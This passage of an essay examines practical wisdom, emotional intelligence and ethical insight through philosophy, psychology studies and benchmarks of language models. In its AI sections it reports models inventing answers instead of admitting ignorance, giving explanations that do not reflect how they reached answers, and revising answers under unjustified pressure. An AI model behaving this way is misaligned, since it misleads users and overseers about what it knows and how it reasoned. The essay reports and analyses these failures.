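Marta first has to notice that both falls happened at night, and that her father no longer mentions his friends. Some philosophers compare this ability to perception. Swartwood and Tiberius give the example of someone who sees that a colleague is always left out of important decisions, and sees this as a reason to speak up for him. A person who doesn't see it will never weigh it, however well she reasons. John McDowell goes further, arguing that in a wise person the right consideration "silences" the others, so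 that keeping quiet about a relative's racist joke doesn't even seem an option. This may be true of the joke, but it seems wrong for Marta, who would be missing something if she stopped seeing the strain on her own marriage as a reason.

She then has to weigh her father's safety against his independence, and both against her marriage. This means deliberating about ends as well as means. Marta doesn't doubt that she should be kind to her father, but she has to work out whether kindness means protecting him or letting him take a risk he has chosen. Valerie Tiberius thinks that wise people have a rough map of their values that shows which matter more and which support each other. The map directs their attention, but they can't deduce a decision from it. Rules have the same limitation. Julia Annas argues that if a moral theory worked like a computer manual, a clever teenager with no experience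 of life could reliably do the right thing by following it, which she finds implausible.

Marta also doesn't know why her father falls. The cause may be his blood-pressure tablets, in which case a doctor could remove most of the problem in ten minutes. Finally, she has to choose how to decide. The night after a fall is a bad time to sign a contract with a care home. She would probably learn more from a month's trial in the spare room than from another month of thinking, and she could easily reverse it.

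### Practical wisdom as an expert skill

Jason Swartwood's theory is that wisdom is the same kind of understanding that experienced firefighters, teachers and military tacticians have. His argument has three steps:

1. Deciding how to act, all things considered, is hard in two ways. Many factors interact in complicated ways, and people also have to get their own feelings and motives to cooperate.
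2. Expert firefighters and teachers make decisions that are hard in the same two ways, and psychologists have studied how they do it.
3. Wisdom therefore probably consists of the abilities that psychologists have found in these experts.

There are five of these abilities:

- intuition, which tells an expert quickly and without effort what to do
- deliberation, for when intuition is silent or inadequate
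- metacognition, which here means knowing when to rely on intuition and when to deliberate
- self-regulation, which is managing one's surroundings, feelings and motives so as to carry out the decision
- self-cultivation, which is choosing practice and experience that will improve the other abilities.

Swartwood's theory, that wise people use both reflection and intuition, is a compromise between two earlier ones. Annas compares virtue to playing the piano or tennis, in which she thinks learners come to grasp principles they can explain. Matthew Stichter compares it to driving, which depends mostly on experience. If Swartwood is right, intelligence as measured by tests should help mainly with deliberation, and long experience should matter more for intuition.

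Critics object that skill, unlike wisdom, doesn't require motivation. A firefighter who prefers to let a building burn is still an expert, but someone who doesn't want to do what she knows is kind seems to that extent unwise. This is a good objection if wisdom means *phronesis*, but the narrow definition already allows for people who judge well and want the wrong things. Kristjánsson and Stichter also object that experts don't usually judge whether the aim of their work is worthwhile. Swartwood and Tiberius reply that some do, such as a good teacher who asks whether grading is worth doing at all.

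A more serious difficulty is explaining how anyone could learn the skill. A firefighter who expects a floor to collapse soon finds out whether it does, but if Marta takes her father in, she will never know how he would have fared in the home. Swartwood and Tiberius answer that part of the feedback comes from reflection, such as comparing a hard case with a clearer one. But reflection can make people's judgements more consistent without making them more accurate. The skill theory is therefore more convincing for decisions that people make often and whose results they see, such as how to calm a family quarrel, than for choices that most people make once or twice, such as whom to marry.

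### Whether practical wisdom is one capacity

Noticing, weighing and self-control may not have much to do with each other. In 2019 Catherine Darnell, Kristjánsson and colleagues proposed a model in which *phronesis* has four functions:

- a constitutive function, which is seeing what is morally important in a situation and which virtue it calls for
- an integrative function, which is deciding what to do when virtues such as honesty and kindness conflict
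- a blueprint, meaning a general idea of what a good life is
- emotional regulation, which is bringing one's feelings into line with one's judgement.

The blueprint supplies the good ends, which makes this a model of *phronesis* and not just of good judgement. The philosopher Daniel Russell objects to the idea that wise people consult such a blueprint directly. He thinks it describes an unfamiliar way of making decisions and makes wisdom too intellectual and elitist. The objection is weaker if the blueprint only guides attention, as Tiberius's rough map does.

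Darnell, Blaine Fowers and Kristjánsson later tested the model on adults and adolescents, using existing measures as stand-ins for the four functions. They reported that a single underlying factor fitted the scores, and that people who scored higher on it showed more prosocial behaviour, such as helping others. This is some evidence that the functions tend to occur together, but it doesn't show that one capacity produces all four. The same upbringing could encourage them all.

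The philosopher Christian Miller is sceptical that practical wisdom is a single trait. Philosophers have assigned it many functions, and he sees little reason to think that one trait performs them all. The virtues might perform some of them. An honest person, for example, already knows not to make blunt remarks about the deceased at a funeral. The psychologist Daniel Lapsley doubts that *phronesis* adds much to what psychologists already study as metacognition, self-regulation and the like. If the sceptics are right, a single score for Marta's practical wisdom would combine separate abilities, like an average of her eyesight and hearing.

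Mario De Caro and Maria Silvia Vaccarezza reply that practical wisdom is a general ethical expertise, and that the separate virtues are the forms it takes in different areas of life. This view handles conflicts between virtues well. If honesty requires Marta to admit that she dreads having her father in the house, and kindness requires her to keep quiet, she can't settle the matter with either virtue alone. But the conflict shows only that she needs some way to settle it, which might not be the same ability she uses to notice her father's loneliness.

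Kristjánsson and Fowers compare *phronesis* to the decathlon. The ten events call for different abilities, but a decathlete also has to divide training time among them and save strength for later events. Similarly, a person could be good at each part of practical wisdom but bad at coordinating them. However, the comparison also gives Miller's view considerable support, because a decathlete's total is the sum of scores from ten separate performances. Better evidence for Kristjánsson and Fowers's view would be a measure of coordination that predicted good decisions even after accounting for people's scores on each part. Until someone finds one, it seems safer to treat practical wisdom as a group of abilities that people need to use together.

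### Intelligent people who judge badly

Good judgement seems to require more than tested intelligence, because intelligent people can be just as prone as others to some common errors of judgement. One such error is myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of one's own opinions or group. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) describes an experiment on American students. Of those who read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, 78.4% thought the United States should ban it. Of those who read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. Students above the median in intelligence were just as biased as those below it.

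Some students may simply have been reluctant to tell a foreign country what to do. A third version, about a Japanese car in Germany, would have helped to rule this out. But Stanovich and his colleagues found the same pattern with very different questions. Smokers were less likely than others to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The researchers found a myside bias on 15 such issues, and it was no smaller among the more intelligent students on any of them. Other laboratories had similar results. Paul Klaczynski's group asked people to find the flaws in imaginary experiments. Those with greater verbal ability reasoned better overall but were no less harsh than others on results they disliked.

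Intelligence does help when people know that they should set their opinions aside. In one kind of test, people are told to accept the premise that all things smoked are good for the health, and to say whether it follows that cigarettes are. More intelligent people do better at this. Stanovich and colleagues conclude that intelligence gives people the mental power to override their opinions, but doesn't make them notice that they need to. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, several other errors are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. One is the framing effect, in which people's choices change with the wording.

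Nearly all of these studies tested university students. In such an able group, intelligence and good judgement could be almost uncorrelated even if good judgement required intelligence. The findings are therefore good evidence that high intelligence doesn't protect people from myside bias, but they don't show that someone of very low intelligence could avoid it.

A person's judgement can also vary with whose problem it is. King Solomon was famous for his advice but managed his own life badly. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) tested whether this is common in a study of 104 students in romantic relationships. About half imagined that their own partner had confessed to cheating, and the others imagined that their best friend's partner had. The students then rated how important it was to learn more about the circumstances and to look for a compromise, and how much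 they had considered other people's perspectives. Raters also counted how many ways each student thought things might turn out.

Students who thought about a friend scored much higher, and the version they received accounted for 25% of the variance in scores. A computer had assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have been about equally intelligent, and the difference came from the situation.

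We could object that people know less about a friend's relationship than about their own, so they are right to want more information. It also isn't obvious that someone whose partner has cheated on them should look for a compromise. A second experiment, with 120 students, partly answers these objections. Some of the students who imagined their own partner cheating had to think about it in the third person, using their own name. This didn't reduce what they knew about the relationship, but they scored higher than those who thought in the first person, and about as high as those who thought about a friend. So distance from the problem seems to matter, though the scores still depend on what the researchers count as wise. A third experiment found the same pattern both in people aged 20 to 40 and in people aged 60 to 80.

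Later studies support the finding. In *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022) call the evidence for it robust. PsyPost reports that they assigned 399 people, recruited online, to think about either their own troubled relationship or someone else's, and again found wiser reasoning about other people's. In a preregistered study, Grossmann et al. (2021) confirmed that reflecting in the third person leads to wiser reasoning.

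### Strategies for problems that calculation can't solve

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi, Grossmann, Bengio and colleagues, 2026) argues that wisdom is a set of strategies for "intractable" problems, which analysis alone can't solve. A problem may be intractable because the goals can't be compared on one scale, because the choice would change what the person wants, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, or because calculating the best answer would take too much computing.

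People deal with such problems partly through what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal procedures like a doctor's risk score. But these strategies can conflict, as do the proverbs "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost." Wise people therefore also need metacognitive strategies, which are ways of monitoring and steering their own thinking. They use these to seek missing information, choose between conflicting strategies, and check that the result is plausible.

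One of the paper's examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who can't explain a patient's symptoms. She recognizes that her usual methods aren't working and consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. She then considers whether the patient is so unusual that the colleague's expertise doesn't apply, and finally accepts his view. Daphne's knowledge of the heart is an object-level resource, and her wisdom lies in how she manages it. This distinction may also explain how intelligent people can judge badly, since they can have excellent strategies but choose the wrong one.

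Johnson and colleagues think that metacognition of this kind is the weak point of current AI systems, which often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance. This is hard to fix with ordinary training, which rewards a model's outputs and not the reasoning behind them, so a model could learn to make seemingly wise decisions for the wrong reasons. They suggest first training a model to recognize which strategy a situation calls for, such as humility, and then training it to carry that strategy out. Alternatively, developers could ask for both a strategy and an answer, and reward the model only if both are right. But the paper notes that models' explanations often don't reflect how they reached their answers, so the strategy a model reports may not be the one it used. They also suggest changing the system's design, for instance by adding a component that makes the model reconsider whenever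 its confidence falls too low.

They would test machines by adapting the tasks psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. The scenarios would have to be detailed, and also new, because models may have been trained on the published ones. Human raters would score the reasoning as well as the conclusion, and other models could replace the raters if their scores agreed with the humans' scores. Some scenarios should concern the AI system itself, such as whether it should carry out a request that may be unethical.

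The theory gives values a small role. Because people disagree about values and today's may be mistaken, Johnson and colleagues would rather give AI systems the right strategies than the "right" values. They accept that most theories of wisdom include concern for others, and suggest that serving the common good is often the best policy even for a selfish agent, since people deal with each other repeatedly and reputations spread. They also note that people who are good at wise metacognition tend to be more cooperative, and hope that wise machines would be too.

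The gang boss's second adviser is a counterexample. He seeks information, admits ignorance and balances the interests of everyone in the family, but none of this gives him a reason to spare shopkeepers who can't hit back. The selfish argument for the common good covers only people who can reward or punish you, so it would be weakest for a very powerful machine. The link with cooperation comes from studies of people, most of whom already care about others to some extent. One of the paper's example strategies, avoiding actions that risk harm according to any of several human norms, still requires somebody to decide which norms count. The theory is a good account of practical wisdom in the narrow sense, but a machine that followed it would still need good ends from somewhere else.

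### Tests of language models

Researchers have begun to test parts of practical wisdom in language models. Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026), in *MEDLEY-BENCH*, gave 35 models 130 problems in fields such as medical diagnosis and computer troubleshooting, most of them without a single right answer. Each model answered alone, reviewed its own answer, and could then revise it again after seeing the opinions of eight other AI systems. The researchers conclude that larger models are better at evaluating reasoning but not at controlling their own reasoning, which includes resisting unjustified pressure to change their answers.

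That would be a parallel to intelligent people who judge badly, but the reported scores don't support it well. The table shows two families of models, in order of size or generation.

| Model | Evaluating reasoning | Controlling its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 38.9 | 39.6 |
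| Gemma-3 (12B) | 69.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 72.9 | 80.1 |

In both families the two scores rise together. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 came first overall and GPT-5.4 came thirteenth, which is better evidence that performance doesn't depend only on size.

When the study's researchers reversed the other systems' confidence figures but left their arguments alone, Claude Haiku 4.5's score hardly moved, while Mistral Small 3.1's shifted by 11.6 points. Some models evidently respond to the arguments, while others are swayed by how confident the other systems appear. The study also included a trial in which five models revised 37% of their claims on average when given a general request to review their work, and 96% when given a checklist of specific questions. It is unlikely that nearly every claim needed changing, so the models seem to have revised because the checklist prompted them to, not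 because they recognized that a revision was necessary.

*AwarenessBench* (2026) compared 18 models with people on more than 14,000 items. The best model beat the human average overall, but most models fell well short of people in metacognition and self-awareness. More advanced models generally did better, although advances in reasoning didn't always improve these abilities.

Other tests come closer to everyday dilemmas but share problems with tests of people. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) gave models a questionnaire on five virtues. The models scored highest on practical wisdom, averaging 90.4 out of 100, and even the lowest-scoring family of models averaged 87.4. When every model gets nearly full marks, the questionnaire does little to distinguish good judgement from knowing which answer sounds wise. *D2VBench* (2026) uses an AI judge to score answers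 to everyday dilemmas. The judge counts how many reasons from a prepared list each answer covers. As with the Berlin test, this favours an answer that mentions every consideration over one that identifies the most important.

*Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing a compromise that both sides of a disagreement could accept, which requires weighing conflicting goals. The task was difficult for the models. In a study with 50 participants, repeatedly giving the models feedback on how empathically close the compromise was to each side's point of view worked better than asking them to reason step by step. Better judgement in disputes between people may therefore depend more on understanding what each side feels than on further reasoning.

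## Social-emotional intelligence

Social-emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions and to understand other people's minds. People need it to work out what each side in a dispute feels. Marta uses it when she realizes that her father jokes about his falls because they frighten him. It helps her judge well, but she could read her father perfectly and still not know whether to sign the contract with the care home.

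### From social to emotional intelligence

Psychologists studied social intelligence before emotional intelligence. In *Intelligence and Its Uses*, Edward Thorndike (1920) distinguished abstract intelligence, which deals with words, numbers and other symbols, from mechanical intelligence, which deals with things like boats and lathes. He added social intelligence, the ability to understand and manage people, or "to act wisely in human relations". He seems to have used "wisely" to mean "effectively", because he thought that a successful politician would usually have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a "confidence man", and might have made a good parish priest with a few extra traits.

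Thorndike thought that the best mechanic in a factory might fail as a foreman for lack of social intelligence. He also expected social intelligence to be hard to test. An examiner could show a child photographs and ask which lady is worried, but Thorndike doubted that pictures could safely replace real people. Salovey and Mayer (1990), in *Emotional Intelligence*, recount that by 1960 the psychologist Lee Cronbach considered social intelligence undefined and unmeasured after fifty years of occasional research. One difficulty was separating it from verbal intelligence. For example, one question that counts as verbal on a standard intelligence test is what you would do with a stamped, addressed letter you found on the pavement. Answering it takes social knowledge and perhaps some morality.

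Salovey and Mayer concentrated on a narrower ability. They defined emotional intelligence as the part of social intelligence that involves monitoring one's own and other people's feelings, telling them apart, and using this information to guide thought and action. In 1997 they divided it into four abilities, which *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025) lists in an updated form. Suppose a head teacher has to tell a popular colleague that he is losing his job. She needs to:

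- perceive emotions, for example by hearing the strain in his voice when he says he is fine
- use emotions to help her think, for example by letting her own unease prompt her to check whether the decision is fair
- understand emotions, for example by foreseeing that his anger may turn to shame when he tells his family
- manage emotions, for example by staying calm herself and letting him leave before the other teachers come back.

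### How psychologists decide which answer is right

In one test of emotional understanding, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and people have to say whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The test's developers chose the correct answers using appraisal theory, the theory that our emotions depend on how we judge what happens to us. Relief is the correct answer because we feel it when something unpleasant ends.

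Most people would also say this, but Alfonso might know that the supervisor's replacement is worse. Anyone who sees the solution to a matrix puzzle can check that it follows the pattern. Questions about emotions rarely have an answer that people can check this way, and psychologists have disagreed for decades about how to score them.

The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) is the best-known test of the four abilities. Its developers first argued that the majority must usually be right, since emotional expressions evolved as signals that people can read. But majority scoring can penalize the most perceptive people. If a photograph shows a frightened man who is hiding it well, and 70% of people see calm while 10% see fear, those who see fear score lower than those who see calm. The developers later recommended using experts instead. An answer chosen by 81% of the experts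 scored 0.81.

Relying on one theory, as in the question about Alfonso, makes the scoring clear, but psychological theories don't fit the facts perfectly, so some correct answers may be marked wrong. Researchers have also tried asking the people in the photographs or stories what they felt. This works for only some questions, and some of those people react in unusual ways.

For the revised MSCEIT, eight psychologists from four continents read manuals summarizing the research, discussed their answers, and discarded questions that had no clear answer. This probably makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, but it may also remove the hardest questions, on which an exceptionally perceptive person might disagree with the experts. The original MSCEIT already measured high ability less precisely than low ability.

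Questions about managing emotions raise another problem, because the most effective response depends on what the person wants. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gives the example of Surbhi, who starts a new job and finds nobody particularly friendly. The possible answers are to see his friends outside work, concentrate on his job, make an effort to talk to people, or leave. Experts chose the correct answer, but if Surbhi took the job for three months to pay off a debt, concentrating on his work might be sensible. Schlegel and colleagues warn that an answer that is right in Australia or Switzerland, where researchers developed the tests they used, may be wrong elsewhere.

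### Whether emotional intelligence is separate from general intelligence

In 2014 Carolyn MacCann and colleagues gave 688 college students the MSCEIT and tests of five other abilities, including fluid and crystallized intelligence. They compared several models of the scores. A hierarchy with *g*, the general factor, at the top and broad abilities below it fitted adequately. Emotional intelligence was one of these broad abilities and correlated 0.80 with *g*. A model with three separate but correlated emotional factors also fitted adequately, so the results don't prove that emotional intelligence is a single ability.

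*A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) used different tests with 830 people and found a similar hierarchy. This matters because so many researchers had relied on the MSCEIT. A manuscript of the study, *Emotional Intelligence as a Second Stratum Factor*, points out that when nearly everyone uses the same test, it is hard to separate the test's peculiarities from the ability it measures.

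*Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* reports that emotional intelligence correlates at about 0.60 with the other broad abilities after correction for measurement error. This agrees well with MacCann's figure of 0.80 for the correlation between emotional intelligence and *g*. If another ability correlated with *g* at 0.75 and shared only *g* with emotional intelligence, we would expect the two to correlate at 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

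A correlation of 0.60 is much higher than any researchers have found between wisdom tests and intelligence tests. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a person in the top half on one ability has about a 70% chance of being in the top half on the other. But among people with the same score on the other ability, the standard deviation of emotional intelligence would still be 80% of what it is in the whole population. So there should be plenty of people with average vocabularies who understand emotions very well.

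Uncorrected correlations are lower. Schlegel and colleagues gave a vocabulary test and tests of emotional intelligence to five groups totalling 467 people. Vocabulary correlated with the five main emotional tests at 0.24 on average. Most of these tests were fairly unreliable, meaning that a person's answers to different questions weren't very consistent, and this weakens correlations. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. For the test with the question about Alfonso, the correlation with vocabulary was 0.37 and the reliabilities were about 0.41 and 0.80:

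0.37/√(0.41 × 0.80) ≈ 0.65.

That is close to the 0.60 reported for the MSCEIT, though such a large correction is uncertain. If the emotional test's reliability were 0.55, the result would be 0.56.

The correlations with vocabulary also varied widely between tests. Of the two tests on how to manage emotions, one correlated with vocabulary at 0.39 and the other at −0.01, so researchers could reach opposite conclusions depending on which they chose. On average, the emotional tests correlated with one another at 0.32, only slightly more than with vocabulary.

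Questionnaires make emotional intelligence look more like personality than intelligence. Some researchers use the term for a set of traits that includes optimism and motivation, which a person can have without being able to read facial expressions. As with wisdom questionnaires, people who lack the ability may also rate themselves too highly, because they can't report what they fail to notice. So even if questionnaire scores are unrelated to intelligence test scores, the ability itself may still be related to intelligence.

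### Knowing what someone feels and being moved by it

Salovey and Mayer count empathy as part of emotional intelligence and define it as both understanding another person's feelings (cognitive empathy) and experiencing them oneself (affective empathy). The strongest evidence that a person can have one without the other comes from research on psychopathy and autism.

*Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared four groups of boys aged 9 to 16, 96 in all. One group had psychopathic tendencies, meaning their teachers reported both serious bad behaviour and a callous, unemotional manner. Another group behaved badly without being callous, a third was autistic, and the rest were ordinary schoolboys.

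To measure affective empathy, the researchers asked the boys to imagine being aggressive towards another boy, and to rate from 1 to 4 how much they would care about results such as making him feel bad. They also asked how much fear or guilt the boys would feel in various situations. To measure cognitive empathy, they told a story in which a boy hides some chocolate in his bag while a girl secretly watches through the window, and asked where the boy thinks she will look for it. In another task, the boys explained what was happening in cartoons of two triangles, one of which might be trying to trick the other.

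The table shows how each group compared with the ordinary schoolboys.

| Group | Number of boys | Fear, and concern for victims | Working out what others think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic tendencies | 21 | Lower | No reliable difference |
| Autism | 21 | No reliable difference | Worse |
| Bad behaviour without callousness | 23 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Differences in age or IQ did not explain these results. But the boys reported their own concern, and a boy who wants to seem tough may say he doesn't care. The boys who behaved badly without being callous presumably also wanted to seem tough, yet they reported as much concern as the ordinary schoolboys, so bravado probably isn't the whole explanation. The small groups are a more serious limitation, because a study with 21 boys in one group and 31 in the other would probably miss a real difference of half a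 standard deviation. The boys with psychopathic tendencies may therefore have been somewhat worse at working out what others think.

The chocolate and triangle tasks also test whether people understand others' thoughts and intentions, which is only part of cognitive empathy. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, describes people with psychopathy as able to work out what others think but less able to recognize emotions, especially fear and sadness. Perhaps people who are unmoved by others' distress also learn less about what it looks like.

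*Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* reports that studies consistently find lower cognitive empathy in autistic people but disagree about emotional empathy, with some finding less than in other people and others finding as much or more. The studies may disagree partly because some researchers measure concern for a suffering person and others measure the observer's own distress. *Dissecting empathy*, by Lockwood, Bird and colleagues, adds that alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings, occurs with both autism and psychopathy, so some differences in empathy might come from alexithymia.

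*Patterns of Contagious Yawning and Itching Differ Amongst Adults With Autistic Traits* mentions studies that found general deficits in empathy in both autistic people and psychopaths, though it still regards the two groups' deficits as sharply different in kind. So we can't say that autistic people simply lack cognitive empathy and psychopaths simply lack affective empathy. But Jones and colleagues describe an earlier study in which autistic children with psychopathic tendencies had difficulties with both kinds of empathy, while other autistic children had difficulties only with understanding other people's perspectives. This would be surprising if understanding others and caring about them were one ability.

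### Emotional skill and bad ends

If people can understand others without caring about them, emotional intelligence should be useful to manipulators. A con man who courts widows needs the same abilities as the tactful head teacher. He has to notice which widows are lonely, foresee when trust will turn into suspicion, and stay calm when a daughter starts asking questions.

Some early definitions of social intelligence fit a con man well. Salovey and Mayer quote one that describes it as "the ability to manipulate the responses of others". They suggest that social intelligence sounds manipulative when its definition leaves out emotions, which may guide people towards kinder behaviour. This is unconvincing, because a con man pays close attention to emotions. Elsewhere in the article, they accept that people could use emotional skills to manipulate others or lead them to "nefarious" ends.

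In *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* (2011), Stéphane Côté and colleagues studied emotion-regulation knowledge, which is knowing how to manage feelings effectively. They predicted that it would help people pursue whatever goals they already had, and so would strengthen the effects of both kind and selfish traits.

They tested the prediction in two studies, which MindBlog's *The Jekyll and Hyde of emotional intelligence* (2011) summarizes. The first placed people in a social dilemma, where each person does best by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. People with a stronger moral identity, meaning that being moral was more important to how they saw themselves, behaved more helpfully, and this relationship was stronger among those who knew more about regulating emotions. The second study measured Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others for one's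 own benefit. More Machiavellian people mistreated others more, and this relationship was also stronger among those with more emotional knowledge. Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* gives humiliating one's coworkers as an example of using emotional skill for harm.

A made-up example shows why averages can hide such a pattern. Suppose people decide how many of ten coins to give to a common fund, and the number is

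5 + (1 + 2*k*)*m*,

where *m* is 1 for someone with a strong moral identity and −1 for someone with a weak one, and *k* is 1 for someone with a lot of emotional knowledge and 0 for someone with little. Among people with little knowledge, those with a strong moral identity give 6 coins and those with a weak one give 4. Among people with a lot of knowledge, the figures are 8 and 2. If strong and weak moral identities are equally common, both groups give 5 coins on average. A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that emotional knowledge makes no difference to generosity, although it triples the gap between the two kinds of people.

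Côté and colleagues compared people who already differed in emotional knowledge, so a related trait, such as general intelligence, might explain the results. Clever Machiavellians may simply be better at getting away with bad behavior. Either way, the results count against a popular mid-1990s book that, according to the Association for Psychological Science, equated emotional intelligence with good character.

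We could still exclude the con man by definition, since the 1997 version of the fourth ability is regulating emotions "to promote the well-being of oneself and others", and he promotes only his own. But a test can't detect this, because he knows which answer would comfort the widow and can choose it. It is also useful to call him both emotionally intelligent and wicked, since the combination explains why he is so dangerous.

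### Language models' scores on emotional intelligence tests

In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel and colleagues gave five tests of emotional intelligence to six language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The table compares their average scores with those of the people who took the tests during their development.

| What the test asks | People | Models |
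|---|---|---|
| What someone in a short story feels | 60% | 78% |
| Which two emotions someone feels in a longer story | 67% | 85% |
| What someone should do about an unpleasant emotion | 52% | 78% |
| How to think about a setback of one's own at work | 56% | 86% |
| How to respond to another person's emotion at work | 45% | 75% |

Overall, the models averaged 81% and people averaged 56%. These models are now about two years old.

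The models might have seen some of the questions during training, because three of the tests are available online. However, they scored 30 percentage points higher than people on the copyrighted questions about setbacks at work, which Schlegel and colleagues could not reprint. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

ChatGPT-4 could also write such tests. It produced 105 new scenarios with answers, and human raters judged 88% of them not very similar to any original. The new tests were as difficult as the originals on average, but some differed greatly. People got 93% right on one new test, compared with 69% on its original, and only 47% on another, compared with 68% on its original. On a few questions, hardly anyone chose the answer ChatGPT-4 had marked correct. Those questions may have been very hard, or ChatGPT-4 may have been wrong.

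*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed et al., 2026) collected 200 conversations between people and anonymous language models. After each turn, the participants recorded how they felt, how the model was behaving and what reply they would have preferred. This partly meets Thorndike's demand for real people, and it uses the participants' own reports to determine what they felt. The study then tested 11 models on recognizing emotions, classifying the model's behaviour, predicting which reply the person preferred, and writing good replies. A model's rank on one task only weakly predicted its rank on the others.

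Lubrano and colleagues conclude that emotionally intelligent behaviour consists of separable abilities. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) similarly describes it as divided across perception, cognition and interaction. With only 11 models, though, two rankings have to correlate at about 0.6 before we can be confident they are related, so moderate relationships could easily have gone unnoticed. Abilities that are separate in language models may also still occur together in people, who acquire them differently.

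The high scores also raise a question about the definition, because the same score can reflect different abilities in a person and in a language model. A person who answers the question about a setback at work is choosing a thought that might calm their own irritation. There is no agreed evidence that models feel anything, so a model's answer may show knowledge of what helps people rather than self-control. Even a person who knows the best response may not manage it when angry.

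Schlegel and colleagues claim only that the models' answers are consistent with cognitive empathy. If emotional intelligence includes sharing other people's feelings, as Salovey and Mayer's account of empathy implies, these tests leave out part of it, and even a perfect score isn't enough to show it. If it consists only of reasoning well about emotions, a machine without feelings could have most of it. The narrower definition seems better because it matches what the tests measure and lets us ask separately whether someone who understands emotions is also moved by them.

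### Which of these abilities wisdom could need

Wisdom about other people requires some understanding of what they feel, but not the ability to read it quickly from their faces. An autistic woman who finds expressions confusing could ask her friends what is wrong and listen carefully to the answers. She may well give better advice than a man who sees at once that a friend is upset and assumes he knows why. Jones and colleagues report that autistic people seem to show as much concern and compassion as others when they have the information they need to understand someone's point of view. In Carinthia, people who said they were good at perceiving and managing others' emotions did somewhat better on the Berlin wisdom test, but participants give advice about imaginary people on that test, so they don't have to read faces.

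Managing one's own emotions is probably more important, at least for anyone whose feelings can distort their judgement, though a machine without emotions would not need this ability. The students who imagined a partner's infidelity reasoned more wisely when they thought about themselves in the third person, a simple way to gain distance from a painful feeling.

Managing other people's emotions is less essential to wisdom. A tactless man who offended everyone he met could still write wise advice to strangers, though fewer people would take it.

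## Ethical insight

Ethical insight is the ability to see what matters morally in a situation and why. We can read people's feelings well without knowing what we owe them.

Suppose Marta's father moves into the care home after all. The staff are cheerful and gentle, but at mealtimes they discuss his bowels across the table as though he weren't there. He doesn't complain, and no regulation forbids it. Ruth, a new carer, sees that they are humiliating him.

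The home's ethics adviser eats in the same room and has never noticed the problem. He can argue brilliantly for either side of any question about consent, but only once somebody raises it. Skill in moral argument helps people defend a view, find contradictions in it and work out what follows from it. Ruth may have very little of this skill. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, writes that a kind person needn't be articulate enough to have the concept of kindness, as long as he sees the kind act as "the thing to do". So people can see why something matters without being able to explain it. Ruth sees why it matters if she objects because of the humiliation and not, for instance, because an inspector might overhear.

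The manager knows every regulation by heart and knows what most people consider decent. This knowledge usually helps, but accepted rules leave things out and are sometimes wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has learned that helping a slave to escape is a sin. He expects to go to hell for it, but he helps his friend Jim anyway. He seems to see something about Jim that contradicts the moral rules he was taught.

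Wanting to act well is also different from ethical insight. One of Ruth's colleagues is devoted to the residents and works unpaid hours for them, but still joins in the talk about bowels. Philosophers agree that someone can mean well and lack ethical insight, but they disagree about whether someone can have that insight and not care.

### Learning to see someone justly

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought moral life consists largely of trying to see other people as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* recounts her best-known example. A mother-in-law, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife, D, brusque, over-familiar and "tiresomely juvenile", though she always behaves politely. Then M reflects that she is jealous and a snob. She tries to look at D afresh, and over time comes to see her as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and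 "delightfully youthful".

Murdoch supposes that D has moved away or died, so M's change of mind can't affect how M treats D. Murdoch thinks M has still done something morally important. The example suggests that philosophers of the time, who paid most attention to choices and actions, had overlooked part of morality. It also shows that a person's insight can improve without any change in conduct, since M sees D more justly but behaves exactly as before.

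We can often tell whether someone has learned something about another person or has only changed their attitude. A sceptic might say that M only decided to be nice, since "juvenile" and "youthful" could describe the same giggle. Murdoch stipulates that M's new view is accurate, and accepts that it might not have been. A mother-in-law who worked just as hard to see a bully as "high-spirited" would be deceiving herself. But M's old opinion depended on jealousy and snobbery, which are poor guides to anyone's character. Her new opinion also has consequences that she could check. If D is spontaneous and not rude, D should be just as informal with people she wants to impress.

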